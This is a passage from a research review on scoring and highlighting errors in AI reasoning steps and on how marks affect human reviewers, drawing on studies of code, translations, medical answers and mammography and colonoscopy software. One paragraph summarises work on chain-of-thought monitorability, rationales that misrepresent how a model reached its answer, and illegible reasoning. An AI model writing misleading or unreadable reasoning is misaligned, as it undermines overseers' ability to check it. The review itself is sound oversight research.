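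On ProcessBench, the benchmark that contains the cosine problem, a verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the first step to score below 0.5 is the predicted error, and that if no step does, the solution counts as correct. The benchmark's main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions in which it finds no error, so a verifier can't score well by flagging everything or nothing.

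The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues' GPRM paper. The middle columns cover Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level part of the benchmark, and the last column averages all four parts.

| Verifier | First error located | Correct solutions left unflagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B, as a judge | 19.0% | 96.3% | 45.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
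| GPRM, 14B | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, as a judge | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

The last of these, o1-mini, is a general reasoning model from 2024 that had no special training as a verifier. The comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so the best current score is probably higher than 87.9.

Two verifiers with similar recall can produce very different numbers of false flags. Suppose that 10 of every 100 Olympiad-level solutions contain an error. At the rates in the table, GPRM would correctly flag about 7 of those 10 but would also flag 20 of the 90 correct solutions. o1-mini would also correctly flag 7 but would flag only 7 of the correct solutions. Both verifiers would also flag the wrong step in some flawed solutions.

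Good step labels are expensive, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes that they still matter a lot for locating errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a verifier without step labels, and its F1 on ProcessBench was 8 to 14 points higher than that of a language model used directly as a judge. The paper notes that finding an error in a flawed solution is generally harder than recognising a correct one. Most rows of the table fit this pattern, especially Qwen's.

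Verifiers do worse outside tidy maths solutions. On a benchmark of AI agents' action logs, GPRM located the earliest error 54% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt.

Errors in raw reasoning traces are also hard to detect. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) labelled the sentences in 13 long traces from DeltaBench, a collection of reasoning traces with marked errors. It compared three detectors, all using GPT-5.

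| Detector | Flag recall | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt: is this sentence wrong? | 66% | 43% |
| DeltaBench's own prompt, adapted to sentences | 4% | 5% |
| Web fact-checking plus a formal logic checker | 80% | 31% |

The first two detectors used the same model on the same traces, so the large difference between them came from the prompt. DeltaBench's original prompt was written for judging whole sections, and the researchers changed it as little as possible, which may be why it failed on single sentences. The third detector is designed to favour recall, so it flags a factual claim if web sources conflict or if it finds none, and it flags an inference if the logic checker can't derive it from the stated premises. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 traces, but they suggest that readers of raw traces should expect more false flags than true ones.

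### Uncertain but right, confident but wrong

A low score can accurately reflect the model's uncertainty and still flag a correct step. The word "At" in the football puzzle is the mildest case, because the alternatives mean the same thing. This can also happen when a problem can be solved in more than one way. If half of the sampled solutions to a geometry problem used coordinates and half used similar triangles, each step would look uncertain even though both methods work.

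In other cases, the model gets a step right but could get it wrong on another try. Wen and colleagues looked for such steps in solutions that had no wrong steps but whose final answers varied when the model tried again. They flagged the tenth of steps with the lowest confidence and had the model rewrite each one ten times from the same starting point. In Llama's maths solutions, the riskiest flagged step went wrong in 31% of its rewrites on average. Flagging such a step might help a developer see where the model could fail next time, but it doesn't help a reader check this solution, because the step is correct.

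Agreement scores have the same problem. In the human check of SpanUQ's training labels, 22.3% of the claims that most samples contradicted were true. The researchers examined 45 of these claims and attributed 40 to real disagreement between the samples, so better software for comparing the samples would have removed only a few of the false alarms.

A high score on a wrong step is more dangerous than a low score on a correct one, because it leaves an error unmarked. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in nearly every sample. If 18 of 20 solutions to the cosine problem used the same wrong symmetry, scoring by agreement would rate the wrong step highly and might flag the two solutions that got it right.

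Wrong claims often go uncontradicted in most samples, which limits how many errors a check for agreement between samples can catch. Of the roughly 370 wrong claims in the SpanUQ check, about 39% were contradicted by fewer than half of the samples, and about a quarter by fewer than a fifth. A system that measured disagreement perfectly and flagged every claim that at least half of the samples contradicted would therefore have caught about 61% of the wrong claims. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also flag more true claims.

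Stepwise Confidence Attribution avoids some of this by comparing steps only with solutions that reach the right answer. But people asking an AI for help usually don't know the right answer. The researchers tried treating the majority answer as correct when they trained the graph version, but this works worst for the models that most need checking. On fact-chaining questions, it lowered AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.78 for DeepSeek, but from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama, whose majority solutions overlapped with the correct ones only 28% of the time.

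A verifier can catch an error that the solving model always makes, provided that its own training didn't teach it the same misconception. This is a good reason to use a different model to check the steps. (A second model can also explain its objection in words, which a later section covers.)

### What written steps leave out

A missing step has no text to score, but some of these methods can still hint at the gap. The logic checker in the DeltaBench test flags any conclusion that its stated premises don't support. But it also flags small leaps that a human reader would accept, which probably contributes to its low precision. Repeated solutions could also help by showing that most of them contain an intermediate result missing from the one being checked. Stepwise Confidence Attribution doesn't identify such omissions, since it scores only the steps that are present.

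Another option is to rate the whole solution for gaps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) uses a language model to rate coverage, meaning whether the written reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A low rating could trigger a general warning above the solution, though it wouldn't show the reader where to look.

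The model may also not have used the written steps to reach its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the rationales models write can mislead readers about this. The steps are also sometimes unreadable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent final response. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems may become harder to monitor.

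How much this matters depends on what the reader is checking. A mathematical proof is valid if each line follows, however the model came up with it, so flags on the written steps are still useful. But if a model recommends a treatment because of a pattern it never mentions, the recommendation could rest on a bad reason even though every written step is true and correctly unflagged.

The text of readable reasoning may not reveal which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the change in the model's expected reward from including it, which they estimate by random sampling. They found that a step's text only partly reveals this importance. A system that reads only the text can therefore flag a wrong step without detecting whether the answer depended on it. A reader who has time to check only a few flags has the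 same problem when choosing among them.

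## Do readers catch more AI errors when uncertain parts are highlighted?

Highlighting can help readers spot errors, but the clearest benefit so far comes from an experiment in which the researchers highlighted every wrong statement and nothing else. Highlights that a working system could produce have had mixed results. In some experiments, people worked faster or felt differently about the AI without catching more of its mistakes. The experiments cover medical answers, code, translations and statements about data. None measured how many wrong steps readers found in a worked solution with highlighted steps.

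### Medical answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, came closest to testing step flags. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions each, along with answers written in advance by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants had no medical job, and they could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

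- The plain display showed the answer with no sign of uncertainty.
- The whole-answer display added one bar, showing how uncertain the model said it was.
- The component display split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, drawn as a diagram, with an uncertainty score on each part.
- The word display shaded each word by its probability, with darker red for less likely words. A slider let readers hide the fainter marks.

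The component display comes closest to flagging individual steps, although it showed a number for every part instead of marking only the doubtful ones.

Overall accuracy ranged from 61.7% with the whole-answer bar to 65.7% with the plain display, and the differences weren't significant. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 50%. The table splits the results by whether the AI was right. A rejected wrong answer counts as a hit and a rejected correct answer as a false alarm.

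| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.8% | 18.0% | 1.0 |
| Whole answer | 43.7% | 23.2% | 0.6 |
| Components | 49.4% | 18.4% | 0.9 |
| Words | 41.7% | 11.9% | 1.0 |

People who saw shaded words rejected fewer wrong answers than people who saw plain text, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall, they agreed with the AI significantly more often (73.0% compared with 67.4%). Their d-prime, a measure of how well they could tell correct answers from wrong ones, was about the same, so the shading seems to have made them more willing to accept answers without changing how well they judged them. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer are fairly predictable, so a page with only a few red words looks reassuring.

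The other differences in the table are less certain. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, and a second set of estimates in the paper differs from these rates by up to five points, though the pattern is much the same. The researchers found no significant evidence that the displays changed how strongly people's agreement with the AI depended on whether it was right. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but its results show no sign of one.

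The component display led people to check the answers less. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for the plain display, and opened links on 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives the component group's rates as 11.8% on correct answers and 20.4% on wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%. People who saw the component display were also less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25 for the plain display.

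Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the scores instead of checking elsewhere, which would be a form of complacency. But the diagram laid out the case for and against each answer, so it could have had the same effect without scores, and no group saw the diagram without them. One participant who skipped the checks explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information.

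Less checking didn't noticeably lower accuracy, perhaps because the checks weren't helping much. The questions were hard for people without medical training. One participant said they had checked carefully by web search and felt very confident, but they got only half of the questions right. The same drop in checking could lower accuracy more on questions that readers can answer with a quick search.

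The experiment can't show which level of detail works best, because the displays also differed in how the researchers computed and drew the scores. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method and kind of picture. Using different methods and pictures is a reasonable way to compare realistic designs, but a better score or a simpler picture might have changed the ranking.

The main problem may have been the scores, since following the highlights can't improve readers' judgment if the highlighted parts have almost no relation to where the errors are. The researchers chose common scoring methods without testing how well those methods picked out wrong answers, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. In some of the tests described earlier, word probabilities and a model's stated confidence did little better than chance at ranking reasoning steps.

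### Better-placed marks on code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary highlights with much better-placed ones. They asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct code from Codex, using the 2022 version of the OpenAI model. Each programmer did three exercises, with up to ten minutes for each. One exercise had no highlights, one highlighted tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

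To predict the edits, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code beforehand, six per exercise, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. No product could do this for new code, so these marks are close to oracle flags, which are placed by people who know where the errors are. The researchers also chose the thresholds so that both kinds of marks covered about the same amount of text.

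One exercise was to convert a number to base 7. The code from Codex was nearly right but added a 0 to every result. The predicted-edit marks highlighted only that 0. The low-probability marks fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", the same problem as with "At" in the football puzzle.

| | No marks | Low-probability marks | Predicted-edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
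| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Usefulness of the marks, out of 7 | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The low-probability marks gave no benefit over plain code. Programmers were significantly faster with the predicted-edit marks than with the low-probability ones, but the speedup over plain code fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed weren't significant either. A gap of 12 to 20 points would matter if it were real, but 30 programmers are too few to tell whether it is.

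Even the test results mostly measure speed. In two of the three exercises, everyone who finished within ten minutes passed every test. With no marks or low-probability marks, about 70% of programmers ran out of time, compared with 44% with predicted-edit marks. Programmers could run the tests whenever they liked, so they knew whether the code still had a fault. Someone reading an AI's argument usually has no such test. The experiment suggests that good marks help people find the source of a known problem sooner, which is easier than noticing that a problem exists.

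Predicted-edit marks did affect where programmers made changes. Programmers edited 64.7% of the tokens with these marks, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens when the code had no marks. Low-probability marks made little difference. Programmers edited 26.1% of those tokens with marks and 23.2% without. They seem to have ignored marks that didn't point to anything worth changing. One programmer said there were so many low-probability marks that they were noise, "so I completely ignored it".

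Programmers also edited only 12.9% of the unmarked tokens when the predicted-edit marks were shown, compared with 20.7% of all tokens when there were no marks. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the marks made programmers complacent, because the 20.7% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked, which programmers often changed even without marks.

The published averages imply that the edit model marked about 23% of tokens. Without marks, the edit rate for the remaining 77% was therefore about

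(20.7% − 0.23 × 46.5%) / 0.77 = 13%

That is almost the same as the rate with the marks present. The estimate is rough because slightly different numbers of people did each exercise with each kind of mark, but it suggests that programmers gave the marked tokens extra attention without neglecting the rest.

The base-7 exercise had one more fault, which the predicted-edit marks didn't reveal. Deleting the extra 0 made the code pass the tests, but it still failed in an edge case they didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with predicted-edit marks submitted code with this fault, as did three of the ten with low-probability marks and two of the eleven with none. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that those with predicted-edit marks submitted it sooner, which could be a sign of overreliance, but these numbers are too small to show much.

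### Planted errors in translations

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested highlights in conditions much closer to ordinary work. Over two weeks, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the text, such as a missing "no", swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms. Each translator worked with one of four displays:

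- Plain text had no highlights.
- Consensus highlights marked text that at least two of three other translators had changed. The researchers treated these as oracle flags.
- Detector highlights came from a separate model, trained on errors that people had labelled.
- Uncertainty highlights came from the translation model. The researchers ran it ten times with parts of it randomly switched off, and marked the words whose probability varied most. This is similar to the disturbance scores that worked fairly well on reasoning steps.

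Each display had only three translators per language, so six per display. The table shows how many planted errors they edited. The last two columns give the average number of major errors of any kind left in a sample of each translator's finished work.

| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
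| None | | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Consensus | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Translators edited 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors when they had highlights. With 13 errors and six translators per display, that is about 47 to 49 of 78 possible edits, compared with about 34 without highlights. This is the best evidence here that highlights from a working system can help people catch more errors.

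Better recall didn't produce a larger gain. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error and the detector highlights covered only 62%, but the professional translators edited 60% of the errors with either. For the uncertainty highlights, r in the earlier formula was 100% but a was only 60%, so translators left two in five of the marked errors unchanged even though the errors were serious.

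Low precision may be part of the reason. The uncertainty highlights covered 16% of the text in Italian and 20% in Dutch, but translators changed only a quarter of the highlighted characters in Italian and a fifth in Dutch. The shares of changed characters somewhat understate the highlights' precision, since correcting a word may mean changing only a few of its letters. Still, several translators complained that the highlights often weren't on real mistakes.

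Three corrupted acronyms accounted for about 40% to 60% of the overall gain. None of the six translators working without highlights edited any of them, while edit rates with highlights ranged from 25% to 58%, depending on the error and the display. This supports the earlier point from mammography that marks help most with errors people would otherwise miss.

The detector left three planted errors unmarked in both languages. Translators who used it edited 36% of these, compared with 39% for translators with no highlights, so on average there is little sign of complacency. But one of the three errors, an addition to the text, was edited by all six translators without highlights and only three of the six who used the detector. With so few people, this difference could easily come from who happened to be in each group.

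The counts of remaining errors are a reason for caution about the planted-error result. Italian translators left fewer major errors with consensus highlights than with plain text, but more with either kind of automatic highlight. Dutch translators did best with uncertainty highlights and worst with consensus highlights. There is no obvious reason for the same kind of highlight to help in one language and hurt in the other, so differences between individual translators seem a more likely explanation. Those differences could also have affected the planted-error figures.

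The effect of highlights on the amount of editing also differed by language. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part. That is possible, but groups of three people are too small to establish it.

Most translators said the highlights, even the consensus ones, hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would have missed. Some said they disregarded the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing errors that weren't highlighted. That is sensible when the highlights miss some errors, but it loses most of the time they were supposed to save. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster.

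### Marks on exactly the wrong statements

Readers did much better when the marks were perfect and came with evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed people ten statements about visits to an online shop, presented as if a chatbot had written them. Four contained deliberate errors. One rounded "1,844 times higher" up to "over 2,000 times higher". Another gave a figure for customers aged 45 to 70 that actually covered customers of all ages, because the analysis had not filtered by age.

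The researchers assigned 30 people to each of three displays. One group saw only the statements, and another also saw the computer code behind them. A third saw a readable summary of the analysis, with red marks on each wrong claim and the part of the analysis that conflicted with it. Participants rated how accurate each statement seemed, from −3 to +3.

| Display | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
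|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| With code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| With analysis and red marks | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. With the analysis and red marks, ratings of wrong statements fell by almost four points, while ratings of correct ones rose. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings, so these readers were much better at distinguishing correct statements from wrong ones.

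This result is a best case for marks, because every wrong claim was red and every correct one was blue. A participant who ignored the evidence and went by colour would have judged all ten correctly. The experiment didn't test misplaced marks or marks without evidence, so it can't show how much the evidence added or whether it would have helped readers reject a false mark. In an earlier experiment that Law and colleagues cite, Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, especially when the interface also highlighted inconsistencies.

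Two of the four errors were missing filters, which makes the result more relevant to reasoning steps, where readers often overlook omissions. Listing the operations behind a number lets readers see when one is missing. The code listed the same operations but was harder to read, and one participant who saw it concluded that the facts mostly matched the calculations.

### Confidence in the whole answer

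A label on the whole answer is simpler than highlights but gives the reader less information. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were correct and some were wrong. The wrong physics answer, for example, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing by mass.

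The researchers compared several ways of showing confidence, including a "high" or "low" label and a percentage (85% or 30%). They assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment measures how much people follow a confidence label but can't show whether an accurate label would help them.

People followed the labels slightly. On average, they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a label that the researchers had assigned arbitrarily affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. The labels had a similar effect on correct and wrong answers, so a low-confidence label didn't help people tell the two apart.

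The indicators' effect on trust disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. In real use, people often never find out, so the small effect seen before that point may be more relevant.

In interviews, eight AI users disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A reader who made the same assumption about highlighting uncertain steps would treat every unmarked step as verified.

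The wording of a warning also seems to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal wording "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Warren and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that highlighted parts of an answer. In the first, Do and colleagues found that highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to validate and increased people's trust. More trust helps only when the answer is correct, and the brief summary doesn't separate trust in correct answers from trust in wrong ones. In the second, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. This could be a shift in response bias, opposite to the one that word shading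 produced in the medical experiment. Whether highlights make readers more or less suspicious may depend on how much of the page they cover.

### Choosing what to check

Readers with little time may benefit from help choosing which marks to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to check long AI answers about historical events, scientific topics and people's lives before passing them to a teammate. Participants could check only five items in each answer. They did the task once with a simple display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, and once with the U-Lens interface.

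U-Lens marks words, sentences and longer passages, as well as pairs of statements that may conflict. It ranks these marks by how much they need attention, explains the concern behind each one and suggests how to check it. Marking pairs can show conflicts that labels on single sentences can't. In an earlier round of interviews, a reader noticed a conflict between two sentences that could each look fine alone. According to one, something had been observed in 1054, but according to the other, it was first detected in 1968.

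Participants finished in 22.3 minutes on average with U-Lens and 28.8 with the sentence labels. With U-Lens, they also used fewer of their five checks on items without errors, so more went to real mistakes. Both displays used the same trained scorer for individual sentences, so the improvement probably came partly from how U-Lens organised and explained the marks, although its marks were also finer.

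Nobody in the experiment checked an unmarked answer, so the experiment can't show that either display is better than plain text. Mei and colleagues also changed many features at once, so the ranking or the explanations might have produced most of the benefit.

### Catching errors, working faster and trusting the AI

People's speed and opinions did not reliably indicate how many errors they caught. Translators edited more planted errors when they had highlights, but most thought the highlights hadn't helped. People who saw component scores on medical answers became less confident but no more accurate. In Law's experiment, both groups read the same statements, but people who saw the red marks rated the chatbot as less reliable overall than people who saw the code did, probably because they had noticed more of its mistakes.

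For catching errors, the quality of the marks seems to matter more than whether there are any. The perfect marks in Law's experiment greatly improved people's judgements, though they came with evidence. Low-probability marks did nothing measurable for programmers, and shaded words mainly made people readier to accept medical answers. The translation result falls in between. It suggests that automatic marks can draw attention to errors that people would otherwise miss, but it rests on six translators per display. (A later section covers how to separate a mark's accuracy from its influence on the reader.)

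All of these experiments used material with far more errors than a good system would produce. Half of the medical answers were wrong, as were four in ten of the statements about data, and every piece of code needed fixing. The translation study used documents in which the researchers' software had found at least three errors. If errors were rarer, as in the earlier 2% example, a larger share of the marks would be false. Most of the experiments also lasted less than about an hour, which gave participants little time to grow tired of false marks or to stop checking the unmarked text.

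## What happens to errors that carry no mark?

Marks can make readers worse at catching unmarked errors. Clinicians who read mammograms with older cancer-marking software recognised fewer of the cancers the software had missed than clinicians who read without it. People checking dictated text showed a similar but less certain pattern. Marks can still help overall if they cover enough of the errors. The programmers and translators in the previous section showed little sign of neglecting unmarked text, so the loss isn't inevitable.

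### Distraction and reassurance

A mark might draw a reader's attention away from unmarked passages. Or the reader might assume that the system has checked an unmarked passage and found it correct, which could lead them to read it less carefully or dismiss a doubt they would otherwise have raised.

Readers can reasonably be somewhat reassured when a step has no flag. In the earlier example of 2,000 steps with 40 errors, 12 of the 1,776 unflagged steps were wrong. An unflagged step therefore has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for a step picked at random, so a reader who is short of time should spend less of it on unflagged steps. But readers may overestimate how many errors the flags catch. Someone who thinks the flags catch 95% of errors would expect only two errors among the unflagged steps, when there are actually 12.

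When a page has no marks at all, no mark can distract the reader from an error, but the absence of marks should be at its most reassuring.

### Cancers that the software missed

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, along with the marks from one such program. The researchers deliberately chose cases on which the software did badly. Of the 30 cancers, it had marked the right place in 10, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9.

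The readers did much worse than expected, so the researchers showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers, who worked without the software. Readers in both groups decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

| Mammograms | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, right place marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong places marked | 53% | 66% |
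| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software did 13 points worse on cancers with marks in the wrong places and 25 points worse on cancers with no marks. Reassurance from the absence of marks can explain the larger drop, but distraction can't, because there were no marks to distract anyone. The unmarked cancers were also harder to see, though, and readers may lean on the software more when they are unsure. Six of the 30 cancers may have been invisible on the images. Without those six, the drops were 12 and 21 points.

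Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked images less carefully. Others may have noticed something abnormal and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The software wasn't designed to help with that decision, but using it this way made some sense because older programs marked so many images that an unmarked one was informative. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports at least one mark on 64% of cases in a set of 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones.

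The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. Readers with the software did somewhat worse even on correctly marked cancers, though that difference wasn't significant, and they recalled fewer healthy women. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. On the unmarked images, d-prime works out at about 0.7 with the software and 1.1 without it, which suggests that reluctance explains only part of the drop. The software group also had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain the drop.

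The readers didn't seem to notice how badly the software was doing. It missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in an earlier trial in which all 20 had used it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five rated its marks as more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

That earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found that the marks had no significant effect on average. But when Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed it, they found that in about 28% of comparisons, a reader had made different decisions on the same case with and without the software. Some of this was probably ordinary inconsistency, but readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software also tended to move towards "no recall" with it. Reassurance would produce this shift, which is a benefit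 for healthy women.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. *The message matters* summarises several in which people searched for cancers on mammograms. Correct marks reduced misses, but when the software marked nothing or marked the wrong area, people missed more cancers than they did without software. Wrong marks also led to more false alarms. For the false alarms, the paper cites both laboratory results and an evaluation by Fenton and colleagues of older software in US screening practice.

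Distraction probably contributes too. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* argues that people search a marked area first and then search the rest less thoroughly. In one of its experiments, participants were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the image had an incorrect mark. They had found the mass in those cases, so the mark must have affected their judgement as well as their search. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments but not in others.

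If marks interfere with searching, hiding them until the reader has finished a first search should help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this. Participants who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and did not have more false alarms. However, they missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because some were unwilling to revise a decision already made. Alberdi's readers had been told to examine the films before looking at the software's output, so an instruction may not be enough if the marks are already available.

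### Better results with newer AI

The best evidence that marks can be part of a successful system comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

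The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that AI support led to more missed cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI than in the standard group, where it was 73.8% (Epocrates). Specificity, the share of healthy women who weren't recalled, was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier analyses of the same trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that AI support raised cancer detection by 29% and cut the number of readings by 44%.

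The AI's greater accuracy probably explains part of the difference from the older results. But according to Lund University, the AI also gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them. Since standard screening uses two readings per woman, a 44% cut in readings implies that roughly seven in eight mammograms had only one human reader. The remaining second readings went to the women with the highest risk scores.

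The trial therefore tested a whole way of working, and its totals can't separate the benefit of the marks from that of the scores. They also can't show how often radiologists found cancers that the AI hadn't marked. Radiologists may have become worse at finding those cancers, with larger gains elsewhere. The trial does show that any such loss wasn't large enough to cancel the benefits, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, including those with low scores.

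### Boxes on live video

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, and AI can draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like one. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

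The benefit to patients is less clear. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that the improvement is greatest for very small polyps and that nobody yet knows whether finding more of these reduces deaths. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, many of them unnecessarily.

The detection rate isn't a good test of what happens to unmarked polyps. If a doctor finds one adenoma with a box around it and overlooks another without a box, the examination still counts as a success. The rate could therefore rise by 8.1 points even if doctors missed more of the polyps that the AI misses.

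Another risk is that doctors who get used to the boxes do worse without them. Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

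Reassurance can't explain this fall, because the doctors knew when the AI was off and so knew that the absence of a box meant nothing. If the AI caused the fall, doctors must have lost some skill or formed a habit of searching less carefully. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal changes or differences between patients could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change.

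A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
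| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which AI helps most with, so they could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot them. That would also fit the Polish result, in which the overall detection rate fell but the number of advanced adenomas didn't.

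AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so the result is weak evidence about beginners in general.

If using marks reduces unaided skill, an experiment that switches the same people between days with marks and days without them will overstate the value of marks. During the experiment, d, the catch rate without marks, would fall, so the marks would look better partly because people had become worse at catching errors without them.

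### Underlined words in speech transcripts

Text is closer to AI reasoning than medical images are, and the most direct test on text dates from 2008. Vertanen and Kristensson, in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, had 16 people dictate short paragraphs to a speech recogniser and then click on every mistake in the transcript. Each person did 20 paragraphs with plain text and 20 in which low-confidence words had a red underline, which was stronger when the recogniser was less confident.

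The researchers divided the errors by confidence score. When underlining was on, the only errors underlined were those scoring 0.9 or less. They applied the same division to the plain transcripts, so they could compare errors the recogniser would have marked with those it would have left unmarked. This is close to the fair test of complacency described at the start of this report.

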